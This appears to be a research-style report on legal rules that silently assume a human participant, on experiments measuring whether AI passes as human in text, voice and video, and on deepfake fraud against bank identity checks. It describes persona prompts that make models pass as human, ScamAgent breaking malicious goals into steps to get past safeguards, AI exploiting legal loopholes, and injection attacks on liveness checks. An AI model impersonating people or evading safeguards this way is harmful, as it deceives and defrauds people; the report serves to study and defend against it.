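# Laws that assume a human being: identity, presence and judgement when AI can act as a person

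## How a law can depend on a human being without saying so

Many legal rules work only if the party on the other end is a living person, but few state this. For example, a rule may let a landowner sign a deed over a video call with a notary, an official who vouches for signatures. The notary has complied with the rule once a person appears on the screen, shows an identity card that matches the name on the deed, and signs. Before AI could generate a face that listens and answers, drafters had no reason to specify that the face must belong to a human being.

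Legal scholars have long studied what happens to a rule when technology changes the facts it depends on. AI raises this problem for many rules at once, because much of the law relies on people turning up, giving a name, signing, answering questions or writing letters.

### Purpose, proxy and link

Lawmakers' *purpose* in making the notary rule was to keep anyone from losing a house to a forger. The rule's *proxy* is what the notary checks because the purpose is hard to observe directly, in this case a face, a card and a signature. The *link* is whatever makes the proxy a good guide to the purpose. A *hidden assumption* is a fact about the parties that the link depends on but that the rule neither states nor tells anyone to check.

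In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) discusses a ban on vehicles in a park. The drafter wants a quiet park and bans vehicles because they are noisy. If manufacturers switch to silent vehicles, the text stays the same but the reason for it disappears. She also points out that traffic law limits how fast people may drive but not how high, because its drafters assumed that cars stay on the ground.

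*Does Technology Require New Law?* (Friedman, 2001) describes a case from family law. For almost all of history, giving birth to a child proved that a woman was its mother, and California let a woman establish motherhood that way. Then doctors learned to implant one woman's fertilized egg in another, and giving birth no longer settled who the mother was, even though the law had not changed. In 1993 the state's highest court had to choose between the woman who bore a child and the woman who was its genetic mother. It chose the one who had meant to raise the child.

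When the fact a law leaves unstated is that a human being is involved, its proxy for that fact can work in one of two ways. Sometimes only a human could produce the proxy, as with a live face or a fluent conversation. In other cases the proxy worked because producing it took a human time and attention. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, calls burdens of this sort latent structural constraints. They arise from the state of technology rather than by design, and they keep some conduct rare without any law against it. Strangers' anonymity, for example, was fairly safe when compiling a file on someone meant days of searching through records. Surden warns that a new technology can remove such a constraint suddenly, and that policymakers tend to notice the interest it protected only after that interest has eroded.

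Effort can also reveal what is in someone's mind. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) uses the term "mental proof" for an observable act that certifies an unobservable mental fact, such as an intention or a state of knowledge. A carefully tailored letter shows interest because an uninterested person would not have bothered to write it. Once AI makes the letter easy to write, it shows much less, and this hurts honest writers too. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, 2026) observes that the availability of AI can weaken a text as evidence even when its author did not use AI.

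Many rules explicitly require a human. *Human-by-Law* (Rinehart, 2026) lists some: US freight trains must carry two crew members, commercial aeroplanes need a pilot and a copilot, and seven states have passed laws in the past year that require human involvement in insurance coverage decisions. Legislators or regulators chose these requirements and can defend or repeal them. If a law assumes a human without saying so, nobody chose that assumption, so nobody has decided what should happen when it fails.

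Whole institutions also rest on hidden assumptions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) traces legal identity back to the Qin dynasty, which imposed surnames on its population as early as the fourth century BCE so that it could tax and conscript them. States now register births and deaths, and a person needs that registration to use the courts and many private services. These systems exist to settle which human someone is, and they assume that there is a human to register.

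### Five facts that used to arrive together

A person who presents a passport at a counter establishes several facts at once, so drafters rarely had to ask which of them their rule required. But one of these facts can be true without the others, and for some of them this happened long before AI.

| Fact | What someone usually checks | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| There is a human at all | Distorted letters that a website's visitor must read and type | A program reads the letters |
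| Which human it is | A face against a passport photograph | A real man presents his brother's passport |
| The human is present now | A live video picture | The right woman appears, in a recording from last year |
| The human intends the act, or judges for herself | A signature or a click | The right woman, at her own desk, clicks without reading |
| Each act stands for one person's effort | A count of letters or applications | One real man sends ten thousand |

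In 2011 President Obama, who was abroad, authorized the use of an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature, to sign a bill into law. A handwritten signature had always shown both that the president had decided to sign and that he had personally done so, and no one had needed to say which of the two made the bill a law. The White House relied on a 2005 Justice Department opinion that a president may delegate the physical act of signing but not the decision to sign. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour use the term *second-order decoupling* for cases like this, where a technical shortcut separates functions that one practice used to serve together, and people have to agree on the purpose of the practice for the first time.

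Their other example concerns judgement and effort. Under "hard look" review, US courts expect agencies to give detailed reasons for a regulation. One theory is that the labour of drafting makes officials think. A rival theory is that the labour is a signal, because an agency willing to do it must value the policy. If an AI system drafts the reasons and the judge finds them complete, something is lost under either theory, since the officials may never have done the thinking and the document took too little effort to show that the agency values the policy. Courts could make up for the lost signal by looking for another sign of commitment, such as the political capital an agency has spent, but that would not restore the deliberation.

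### Impersonation, synthetic persons and delegation

AI can stand in for the expected human in three ways. *Impersonation* is passing as a particular real person without that person's consent. A *synthetic person* is an invented human identity with no real person behind it. In *delegation*, an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as filling in forms or making calls, acts for a real person with their consent.

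The harm differs in each case. Impersonation has a victim who may eventually notice that her house or savings are gone. With a synthetic person, the loss falls on the bank or the public purse, and there is no real person of that name to notice the fraud and complain. Delegation may cause no harm. The named person exists and has agreed, although she is absent when the agent acts and may never have looked at the particular decision.

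A rule aimed at impersonators can easily block an AI agent that a person has authorised. Suppose that a telephone company, worried about cloned voices, tells its staff to end any call in which they detect synthetic speech. The instruction stops a thief who has copied a customer's voice to take over her number. It also cuts off a customer who can no longer speak and has sent her own AI agent to change her tariff. The two callers differ in whether the account holder agreed, which the staff are not checking. If they asked instead for a code that the customer issues to her agent and can cancel, her agent would get through and the thief would not, unless he had stolen the code as well.

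In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch identifies an unstated assumption in European consumer law that the person who decides to buy is a human being. EU law requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay. When an agent places the order, it is hard to say who has acknowledged anything, even though the buyer may have wanted that purchase. Disclosure duties have a related weakness, since lawmakers shaped them around the limits of human attention, which software does not share. Hadfield and Koh add that AI agents have no equivalent of the registers that identify people and companies, so a trader has no standard way to look up whose agent it is dealing with.

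### The argument in steps

The general case against a rule of this kind runs as follows.

1. Lawmakers adopt the rule for a purpose.
2. Officials cannot observe the purpose directly, so the rule has them check a proxy.
3. The proxy tracked the purpose because only a human could supply it, or only at a human's cost.
4. AI can now supply the proxy cheaply.
5. So the rule no longer secures its purpose.

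Most of the dispute is about the third and fourth steps, and the answers vary from rule to rule. The third step, whether a proxy was reliable because a human supplied it, depends on historical evidence. For example, a village notary who had known the signer for twenty years did not rely on the signature. The fourth step, whether AI can supply the proxy, has to be measured, and the results may differ between text and live video.

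A proxy was never perfect, as Bennett Moses stresses, so what matters is how much worse it has become. In an invented example, 990 genuine applicants and 10 impostors take an identity check that passes 99% of the genuine applicants and 1% of the impostors. About one accepted applicant in 10,000 is then a fraud. If AI lets half of the impostors through, the figure rises to about one in 200. If AI also makes attempts so cheap that 100 impostors apply, it reaches about one in 20. Only the first increase comes from the check getting worse. The second comes entirely from the number of attempts, which a laboratory test of the check would miss.

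One of the sceptics' replies is that impersonation is old, and that people forged signatures and sent stand-ins to examinations long before computers. That is true, so a single story of a deepfake (AI-made or AI-altered media that shows someone doing what they did not do) proves little. Better evidence would compare AI fraud with the older kind on how often an attempt succeeds, what it costs, and how many attempts one offender can make.

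Another reply is that few regimes rely on a single check. The strength of that reply depends on whether the checks fail together. Three checks that each miss one impostor in ten will together miss one in a thousand, but only if their failures are independent. If the document, the face and the voice all reach the examiner through one video feed, someone who controls the feed may defeat all three, and the checks together could miss close to one impostor in ten.

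The most serious reply is that flexible law adapts. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the general tools of the common law already suffice, and that legislatures which panic over new technology replace them with "bespoke but brittle rules". Maarten Herbosch, whose work appears in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), likewise thinks tort law needs only targeted refinements to deal with AI agents. Police powers provide a precedent. According to the legal scholar Orin Kerr, quoted in *Privacy Nicks* (2024), when new tools expand or contract those powers, US courts adjust constitutional protection against searches to restore the earlier balance.

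The strength of this reply depends on how quickly courts and agencies adjust, and their record is mixed. When businesses moved their accounts onto computers, printouts fell outside the exception that let courts admit business records, and many judges changed the rule. A California statute of 1872 took longer to change. It conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. Parties were using blood tests as evidence in paternity suits by the 1930s, but the state did not let those tests rebut the presumption until 1980. The objection that rules tied to one technology are brittle also applies to existing rules that name a video call or a typed puzzle as the way to recognize a person.

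### Three ways for a rule to fail

The drafters of the US federal rules for commercial vehicles assumed a human driver. *Review of the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations for Automated Commercial Vehicles* (Perlman, Bogard and colleagues, 2018), a US Department of Transportation study, tested those rules against designs ranging from driver-assistance features to trucks with nobody on board. The reviewers looked for requirements that automated trucks could not meet, requirements that would add cost without adding safety, and what they called "loopholes". Their questions also suit AI that acts as a person, where a rule can go wrong in three ways.

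People can comply with the text of a law and still defeat its purpose. A notary on a video call can follow every required step while a forger posing as the owner sells the house. A court may later hold that the owner never appeared and undo the sale, but by then the money may be gone. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the possibility that AI systems will exploit such gaps themselves, including "legal zero-days", which are undiscovered weaknesses in a legal framework.

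A law that assumes a human being can bar something harmless. Limits on driving hours exist because people get tired, so applying them to a driverless truck would keep it parked for no gain in safety. A telephone company makes the same mistake when it hangs up on its own customer's AI agent.

A law can depend on a human being without its text mentioning one. The truck reviewers asked whether the regulations ever require a truck to have a licensed human driver, rather than only requiring drivers to hold licences. Court filings are an example that has been measured. US federal courts accept complaints from people without lawyers, and the work of writing one used to limit how many arrived. *The New Pro Se* (2026) estimates that a net 13.9% of the complaints these litigants have written without a standard form since AI tools became available show signs of AI drafting. The study found wider participation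 but no matching improvement in results. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the work of writing a complaint was a useful filter or merely an obstacle. Surden notes that such constraints block harmless and even desirable conduct along with unwanted conduct.

The repairs can conflict. If lawmakers respond to the forged deed by requiring everyone to attend in person, they stop the forger but also shut out the owner who is abroad or bedridden.

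### Why fixed methods age faster than standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers fill in a rule before people act, while a court or agency fills in a standard afterwards (Kaplow, *Rules Versus Standards*, 1992). "Compare the customer's face with the passport photograph over live video" is a rule. A duty to form a "reasonable belief" about the customer's identity is a standard. Once convincing fake video is common, a belief that rests on video alone is no longer reasonable, so the duty becomes stricter without any amendment. The rule still allows the same video check until someone amends it. If the rule is in a statute, judges may have little room to update it. This problem led Guido Calabresi to write *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982). Macisaac's *Common Sense About the Age of Statutes* describes that book's concern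 as the unpalatable task of applying obsolete statutes.

Lawmakers keep writing rules because broad standards give too little guidance. Friedman observes that a law as broad as "maximize economic efficiency" would never need updating, but that nobody could predict its results at a reasonable cost. Bennett Moses makes a similar point with car brakes. A law that requires one braking technology excludes better ones. Setting a stopping distance instead allows any brakes that meet it, but would unfairly exclude a future car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Only wording as broad as a duty to preserve human life would suit every invention, and that is too vague for an engineer to design a car from.

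Standards can also carry hidden assumptions. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points to negligence, which measures conduct against a "reasonable person", and to criminal intent, which requires a "guilty mind"; neither fits an AI agent easily. Large organizations also soon turn open standards into specific rules. A bank with thousands of clerks cannot just tell each of them to be reasonable, so it will write a checklist that names a method. That method will become outdated, as it would in a statute, unless someone has the job of revising it.

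## How well AI passes for a person in text, voice and video

A rule that checks a face, a voice or a conversation is at risk only if AI can produce a convincing one. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some test whether people mistake an AI for a human being, which is enough for a synthetic person to pass. Others test whether people mistake it for a particular human being, which impersonation requires. The results differ between the two questions, and between text, voice and video.

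### Text

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants. The judge held two conversations side by side, one with another participant and one with an AI, both of which tried to come across as human. After at most five minutes the judge had to pick the person. A judge who guessed at random would mistake the AI for the person in half of the games.

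The researchers later repeated the test with 205 new participants, who had to keep talking for fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used the newer GPT-5. In both rounds they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak imitation.

| AI witness | Judges picked it as the human, 5 minutes | Same, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
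| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

The persona made a large difference. Without it, the model had some background about the game and instructions to convince the judge that it was human. The persona prompt added instructions to act like a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose that wording after trying five prompts on seven models, and a fraudster could test prompts the same way.

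Judges picked GPT-4.5 over the actual human 73% of the time. This can happen because judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people write, and a real person may fit that idea less well. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its instructions, although the people who tried this may have been better judges anyway. Judges with more chatbot experience were not consistently more accurate.

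Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected AI to do worse in Finnish because it is rarer than English in training data and its everyday form differs a lot from the written one. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The model, ChatGPT 5.2, wrote its own instructions for passing as a person. Of 36 judges, 17 picked the human, 16 picked the AI and 3 were undecided. Judges who went by language, particularly colloquial Finnish, were wrong more often than right, while those who probed for known weaknesses of AI did better. The result rules out a reliable ability to spot the AI, but 36 judges are too few to rule out a modest one.

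Software can be better than people at telling a human from an AI in conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automated judges could pick the human in 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right 89% of the time. The original human judges were right in 55% of these games, and in only 40% of those where the AI had a persona. Accuracy did not simply rise with the length of the conversation. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time on ELIZA, which suggests that it recognizes the style of familiar language models and could miss an unfamiliar one.

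Some evidence points the other way. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) reports a small experiment with group chats in which people could generally tell the AI agents from the humans. A group chat lets each reader compare several participants, and an AI has to fit into a conversation with all of them.

There is little evidence on how well AI can imitate a particular person to people who know them, which is harder to study. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that drew on ten years of one author's private messages, using 20 of the author's friends and colleagues. In ten rounds, the judge chose between the system and another friend imitating the author, and picked the system seven times. In twenty rounds, the judge chose between the system and the author, and picked the author 13 times. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, so the experiment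 cannot show whether friends can spot the imitation.

### Voice

In a 2023 experiment, *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, listeners misjudged whether speech was real or synthetic in about a quarter of the clips, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand barely helped. Voice-cloning tools have improved since then, and anyone can buy them.

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 speakers from two short recordings each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was that speaker's clone, listeners judged that both came from the same person about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two real people with similar voices, the typical listener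 made the same judgement about 11% of the time. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, slightly better than guessing.

The clones did less well in a larger experiment. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) used recordings of 100 public figures from interviews and podcasts and collected judgements from 1,290 listeners. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of its source to be the same person 59% of the time, only ten points below the 69% for two real recordings of one speaker. For two different speakers, the figure was 26%. The 69% figure is just as important for the law, because it means that listeners rejected the right person nearly a third of the time. An unfamiliar voice was therefore weak proof of identity even before voices could be cloned.

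Listeners judge voice clones to be human about as often as real voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments with 50 listeners each, listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human. When the researchers added generic AI voices, which are not copies of a real person's voice, the figures were 70% for clones and 72% for real voices, but only about 40% for the generic voices. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from every clip, including the real ones, which took away some of the cues that a listener on the telephone might use.

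All of these experiments used recorded clips, and a conversation is harder to fake. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech. The 397 judges who heard recordings of the conversations took the systems for human in 7% to 31% of trials, and real people for human in 87% of English conversations and 70% of Chinese ones. The systems mostly made sense, but their rhythm and emotional expression revealed them as machines. The researchers had collected these judgements by September 2025, over a year ago.

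When listeners can compare newer synthetic speech directly with a person, they still usually judge the person to sound more human. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, had six commercial systems speak the same lines as actors playing customer service staff, over a simulated telephone line. Listeners chose the system as sounding more like a real person in 19% of trials. This was a demanding test because they heard both versions back to back, whereas a bank clerk hears only one voice. The systems also used stock voices and had no information about the conversation, while an impersonator would use a cloned voice and could direct its delivery.

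Only one of these experiments used the kind of call a fraud victim receives, and it was very small. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam-call clips to 22 people, who correctly identified the voice as AI or human 37.5% of the time. Most listeners mistook six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. The clips used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the low score may partly reflect those particular voices.

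### Video

Results vary more for video than for text or voice, mainly because the fakes themselves vary more. According to *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* (2024), viewers in one early experiment caught 71% of low-quality deepfakes but only 24% of high-quality ones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid also describe some experiments in which viewers were barely better than chance at judging videos of people talking, and a large one on fabricated political speeches in which they were right at least 80% of the time. Political speeches may be easier to judge because viewers know the speaker and have some idea of what he would say.

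*Is this real?*, published in January 2026, found that people told real videos from deepfakes rather well, and did better than the detection software. The wider literature is less encouraging: Bhatti and colleagues report that a meta-analysis of 56 studies, covering several kinds of fake media, concluded that human detection is inconsistent and often too weak to rely on. Most of these studies are limited because the viewer watches a finished clip and cannot ask the person on the screen anything.

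Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, combined a language model, a synthetic voice and a moving face into an AI agent, told it to present itself as human, and had it hold live video calls with 200 people. The participants did not know beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. Afterwards 80.5% said they had realized within ten seconds, and another 13% within thirty. Only 1% said they never had. Participants mentioned unnatural movement most often, followed by the tone of the voice. Replies also took 3.8 seconds on average to begin, compared with about a quarter of a second when people talk face to face.

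These figures probably overstate how quickly people noticed. The researchers asked people how long it had taken them to realize that the other party was an AI, so people knew this by the time they answered, and few like to admit that they were fooled for ten minutes. Even so, the gap between this result and the one for text is far too large for hindsight to explain. The agents used off-the-shelf faces and, in many cases, language models that were already old when the paper appeared in June 2026, so a careful attacker could do better.

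Detection software also missed some of the fakes. Barrington and colleagues ran existing detectors on the recordings and measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses fakes as often as it wrongly flags real people. The lowest rate was 8% for the text of the conversation, 23% for the sound and 33% for the picture. The detectors did worst on the picture, where people found fakes easiest to spot.

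### A person behind a mask, or a machine alone

The best-known deepfake fraud began in early 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call, saw what looked like the finance chief and several colleagues, and sent HK$200 million (about US$25 million) in 15 transfers. Hong Kong police said that February that everyone else on the call was fake, CNN and other outlets reported. Arup confirmed in May that it was the company involved.

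Investigators in the case believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance, using public footage of the executives and AI-made voices. The figures on the screen gave orders and hardly interacted with the employee. The police account therefore does not support the common claim that the case proves AI can now hold a convincing video meeting. People planned the fraud and sent the messages. The employee trusted the call because it showed so many familiar faces, all of which came through a single feed that the criminals controlled.

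In the Arup case, AI supplied a *mask*, a synthetic face or voice that hides the people running the deception. A criminal can also use a mask live, with software that replaces his face or voice as he talks. Because he answers questions himself, he avoids the slow replies that gave some of the AI agents away, but he has to take part in every call. An AI acting alone is less convincing in speech and video, but one criminal can run thousands of copies. The distinction matters for any rule that depends on whether a human is present, because a criminal using a mask is present but is not the person he claims to be.

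Evidence on machines that act alone comes mostly from experiments. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, a system that connects a language model to a synthetic voice and a telephone line. In controlled tests, it got sensitive information from a substantial share of the people it called. They also describe ScamAgent, which keeps track of a conversation over many turns and breaks a malicious goal into steps that get past a model's safeguards.

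Outside the laboratory, University of Zurich researchers admitted in 2025 that they had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum over several months. They posted the comments under invented identities, including that of a trauma counsellor, and the forum's users did not know. The researchers said they had read each comment before posting it, so the system did not act entirely on its own.

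### What the experiments leave out

A judge in a Turing test knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine, whereas nearly all the calls a bank clerk takes are genuine. A clerk who can't reliably recognize cloned voices would therefore mostly flag real customers. Suppose that one caller in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and that clerks do as well as the listeners who recognized 61% of clones and accepted 67% of real voices. In 100,000 calls, they would catch 61 of the 100 clones and wrongly suspect about 33,000 genuine customers. No bank could work with that many false alarms, so in practice clerks would learn to give callers the benefit of the doubt, and would then miss most of the clones.

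Training seems unlikely to improve detection quickly. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief practice changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make their answers more accurate. Longer training might work. Jones and Bergen also suggest testing experts, raising the stakes and extending conversations to an hour or more.

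A notary or clerk can use checks that experimenters rule out. Wellyanto and colleagues barred judges from asking personal questions, such as what they had given the author for a birthday, because the answer would have decided the test. A real clerk can ask such questions, or ring the customer back on a number already on file. These checks do not depend on how the caller sounds, but they fail if an impostor has stolen the answer or taken over the telephone number.

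A long relationship should also make an imitation easier to spot. In the Individual Turing Test, an experiment cited by Wellyanto and colleagues, AI replies in the style of a real person fooled strangers far more often than acquaintances. But familiarity doesn't always protect people. Jones and Bergen's undergraduates could quiz each other about their campus, yet they picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student 69% of the time. Fakes of colleagues also fooled the Arup employee.

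In one way, the experiments also make people look better at stopping fraud than they are. They report an average over many voices or conversations, while a criminal chooses the best clone and tries again after a failure. If clerks catch 80% of attempts, a criminal who tries five different clerks has about a two in three chance of getting past at least one, assuming that none of them warns the others.

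### What each channel can still prove

The evidence is strong enough to drop the assumption that a stranger in a text chat is human. An ordinary reader cannot tell after chatting with a stranger for a quarter of an hour. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, Jones likewise says that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is a person. It is not yet known whether AI can imitate a particular person well enough to fool a close friend.

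A voice is now poor evidence of who is speaking, and a short recording is poor evidence that a person spoke. A long, unscripted phone call may still reveal that the speaker is a machine, but the best evidence for this comes from 2025 systems. Such a call would not expose a human thief speaking through a clone of a customer's voice.

Live video gives the best protection against an AI acting alone, at least until the delays and odd movements disappear. It protects much less against a person using AI to look like someone else. A notary who asks an unexpected question over video learns that a person is there to answer it, but not whether that person owns the house.

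## Customer identity checks at banks

A bank that doubts a caller can ring the customer back on the number in its files. It has no such number for a stranger who wants to open an account, so it has to establish his identity mostly from what he supplies himself. Identity here means that the applicant is the particular person he claims to be. Bankers call the duty to check this *KYC*, short for "know your customer". It exists to stop criminals and terrorists from moving money under names that lead investigators to nobody, or to the wrong person.

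### What the US rule requires

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress ordered the Treasury to set minimum standards for identifying bank customers. According to the FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, the resulting rule applies to every account banks have opened since October 1, 2003. The current text is 31 CFR 1020.220, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

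Before opening an account, a bank must collect the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. For an American this is a taxpayer number, usually the Social Security number. A foreigner can give a passport number instead. Under guidance from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that fights money laundering, and from the bank regulators, these four items are a minimum, and banks should collect more where the risk calls for it.

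The bank must then verify the customer's identity, and it may do so within a reasonable time after the account opens. A new customer may therefore move money, on terms the bank sets, before that check is complete.

Banks can verify a customer's identity with documents, other methods, or both. The usual document is an unexpired government-issued card or passport that bears "a photograph or similar safeguard". Other methods include contacting the customer, checking their details against credit bureau files or a public database, and asking another financial institution for a reference.

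Whichever identity checks a bank uses, its procedures must enable it to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. The bank bases those procedures on its own assessment of the risks, including those of each way it lets people open accounts. Its written procedures must also cover cases where it cannot form that belief, including when to refuse or close the account and when to report the matter to the government. The rule sets no accuracy target for these checks.

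### A photograph that nobody has to compare

The rule never required customers to come to a branch. It requires a bank's non-documentary procedures to cover customers who open an account "without appearing in person at the bank." Congress had also directed the Treasury to consider the various methods of opening accounts. It is therefore wrong to say that AI has defeated a law built around face-to-face banking.

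The rule's methods for checking identity contain unstated assumptions. The rule mentions a photograph on the document but does not require anyone to compare it with the customer's face. Nobody had to write down that requirement when customers came to a counter, because the clerk could see both the card and the customer. When the customer is elsewhere, the photograph is useful only if the bank obtains a second picture that it can trust.

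In a database check, a name, birth date and Social Security number that match a credit bureau's file show that someone of that name probably exists. They show that the applicant is that person only if few other people know the details, which is a poor assumption after years of data breaches. A criminal can also build up a credit history for an invented person, whose details will then match. Contacting the customer is no more reliable when the applicant supplied the telephone number.

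One bank's mistake can also spread to another. The rule lets a bank rely on an identity check by another federally regulated institution if doing so is reasonable and the other institution certifies its anti-money-laundering programme every year. If an impostor deceives the first bank, the second may accept him without looking at his face.

### Opening an account by phone

A typical banking app puts the applicant through four steps.

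The applicant first photographs an identity document. Software reads the text and looks for signs of forgery, such as a wrong typeface, a misplaced security feature or traces of editing around the portrait. This step is meant to check that the document is genuine. It does not check who is holding the document, and often cannot confirm that anyone has the physical document, because a good scan of a real passport can look much like the passport itself.

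The bank then compares the name, birth date and number with outside records. This catches invented numbers and the documents of people who have died. It does little against an impostor using someone else's genuine document, since every detail on it is correct.

In the third step, the applicant takes a selfie, and software converts the selfie and the document portrait into lists of numbers that describe each face. It accepts the pair if the lists are similar enough. The bank or its supplier sets the threshold. A stricter threshold turns away more impostors, but also more genuine customers who have aged or grown a beard since their document photo was taken. Whatever the threshold, the step relies on the selfie being a picture of the applicant. A picture that mixes the applicant's features with the victim's may be similar enough to pass.

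Liveness detection is supposed to confirm that the camera is capturing a live person. Some systems look for skin texture and depth in an ordinary selfie. Others have applicants turn their heads, or light their faces with a random sequence of colours from the screen and check that the reflections match. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, published by Brightside, a company that sells fraud training, describes liveness detection as a test of presence, unlike face matching, which tests whether two pictures are consistent.

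These four checks are not independent. The document, selfie and liveness video usually all come from the applicant's phone, so an impostor who controls what the phone sends may defeat all three at once, and can buy the data for the fourth.

### Holding up a mask and replacing the camera

An impostor can try to fool a face check in two ways. In a *presentation attack*, he shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a screen playing a video or a silicone mask. In an *injection attack*, he feeds synthetic media into the check in place of the camera signal. iProov (2026), a company that sells liveness checks, adds the *replay attack*, in which he sends a recording of a session that the real customer completed.

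Liveness software looks for physical traces of a fake held up to the camera, such as the flatness of a photograph, the faint pixel pattern of a screen, or the edges and wrong sheen of a mask. An injected video need not have any of these traces, since nobody filmed a screen or a mask to make it. A check that is excellent at catching masks can therefore miss an injected deepfake completely, which is why the defences against the two kinds of attack differ.

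To catch injection, the bank has to verify where the picture came from as well as what it shows. Its app can check that nobody has modified it, that it is running on a real phone, and that the video comes from the phone's camera rather than from software that imitates one. A random prompt to turn the head helps against recordings, because the impostor cannot know the direction in advance. It helps less against a live face swap, because the software turns the false face when the impostor turns his head.

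### Dozens of accounts at ABN AMRO

The best-documented case comes from the Netherlands, where prosecutors told an Amsterdam court in March 2026 that a man had opened 46 accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, one of the country's largest banks. The bank's app required a photo of an identity document and a selfie, and the man had altered pictures of his own face to resemble the portraits on the documents (DutchNews.nl report from the hearing, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, 2026).

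The documents were genuine. Some came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam and sent a copy of their identity card at the supposed landlord's request. The man said he knew nothing about the deepfakes. He told the court that he had taken photographs of himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had produced the images by controlling his computer remotely.

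The court convicted him on June 17. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026), a Dutch news site's summary of a newspaper report, gives the number of accounts as 47 and the sentence as two and a half years, six months of it suspended. He had opened accounts for months, and criminals used them for, among other things, phone fraud in which the caller poses as the victim's bank. He must also pay the bank more than €13,000 (Drimble, *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, 2026), about twice what prosecutors had requested in March. The count of 46 or 47 accounts comes from press reports of the hearing and the verdict, which otherwise agree on the relevant facts.

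He was caught because he carelessly paired a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man in one application. Brightside says a human reviewer noticed this after the software had accepted the match. Dozens of other applications got through, either because human reviewers missed them or perhaps because no human looked at them.

iProov, which sells liveness detection, argues that the bank lacked an advanced form of it and that such a check would have flagged the selfies. But iProov acknowledges that public reporting does not reveal how the man submitted the images. The bank needed to stop accepting uploads if he sent them as files, or to protect against injection if he fed them into a live camera session. The count of 47 accounts also includes only those the bank found.

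iProov reports that Hong Kong police arrested eight people in April 2025 over 44 account applications that used 21 stolen identity cards. The group had merged their own faces with the portraits on the cards. About 30 of the applications succeeded, or roughly two in three.

### What tests have measured

Independent testing is most advanced for masks and photographs. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an evaluation of 82 software liveness detectors from 45 developers, tested against nine kinds of presentation attack. Some products detected two or three kinds well, but none detected all nine. The evaluation covered only presentation attacks, so it does not show how well these products detect injected video.

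Most figures on injection attacks come from companies that sell protection against them. iProov reports that injection attacks on Apple's mobile system rose by 1,151% in a year. That percentage means little without the starting number, since a rise from 2 attacks to 25 would produce almost the same figure. Brightside, which also sells security services, cautions that suppliers have a commercial reason to make the threat look large and that their methods are not comparable. It uses their numbers only to judge whether attacks are rising or falling, which seems right.

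A bank also needs to know both how often its check accepts a fake and how often it rejects a real customer, because a supplier can improve either rate by worsening the other. A claim to stop 99% of deepfakes is incomplete unless the supplier also states the share of real customers rejected and describes the fakes used in the test.

### A 99% check and a hundred attempts

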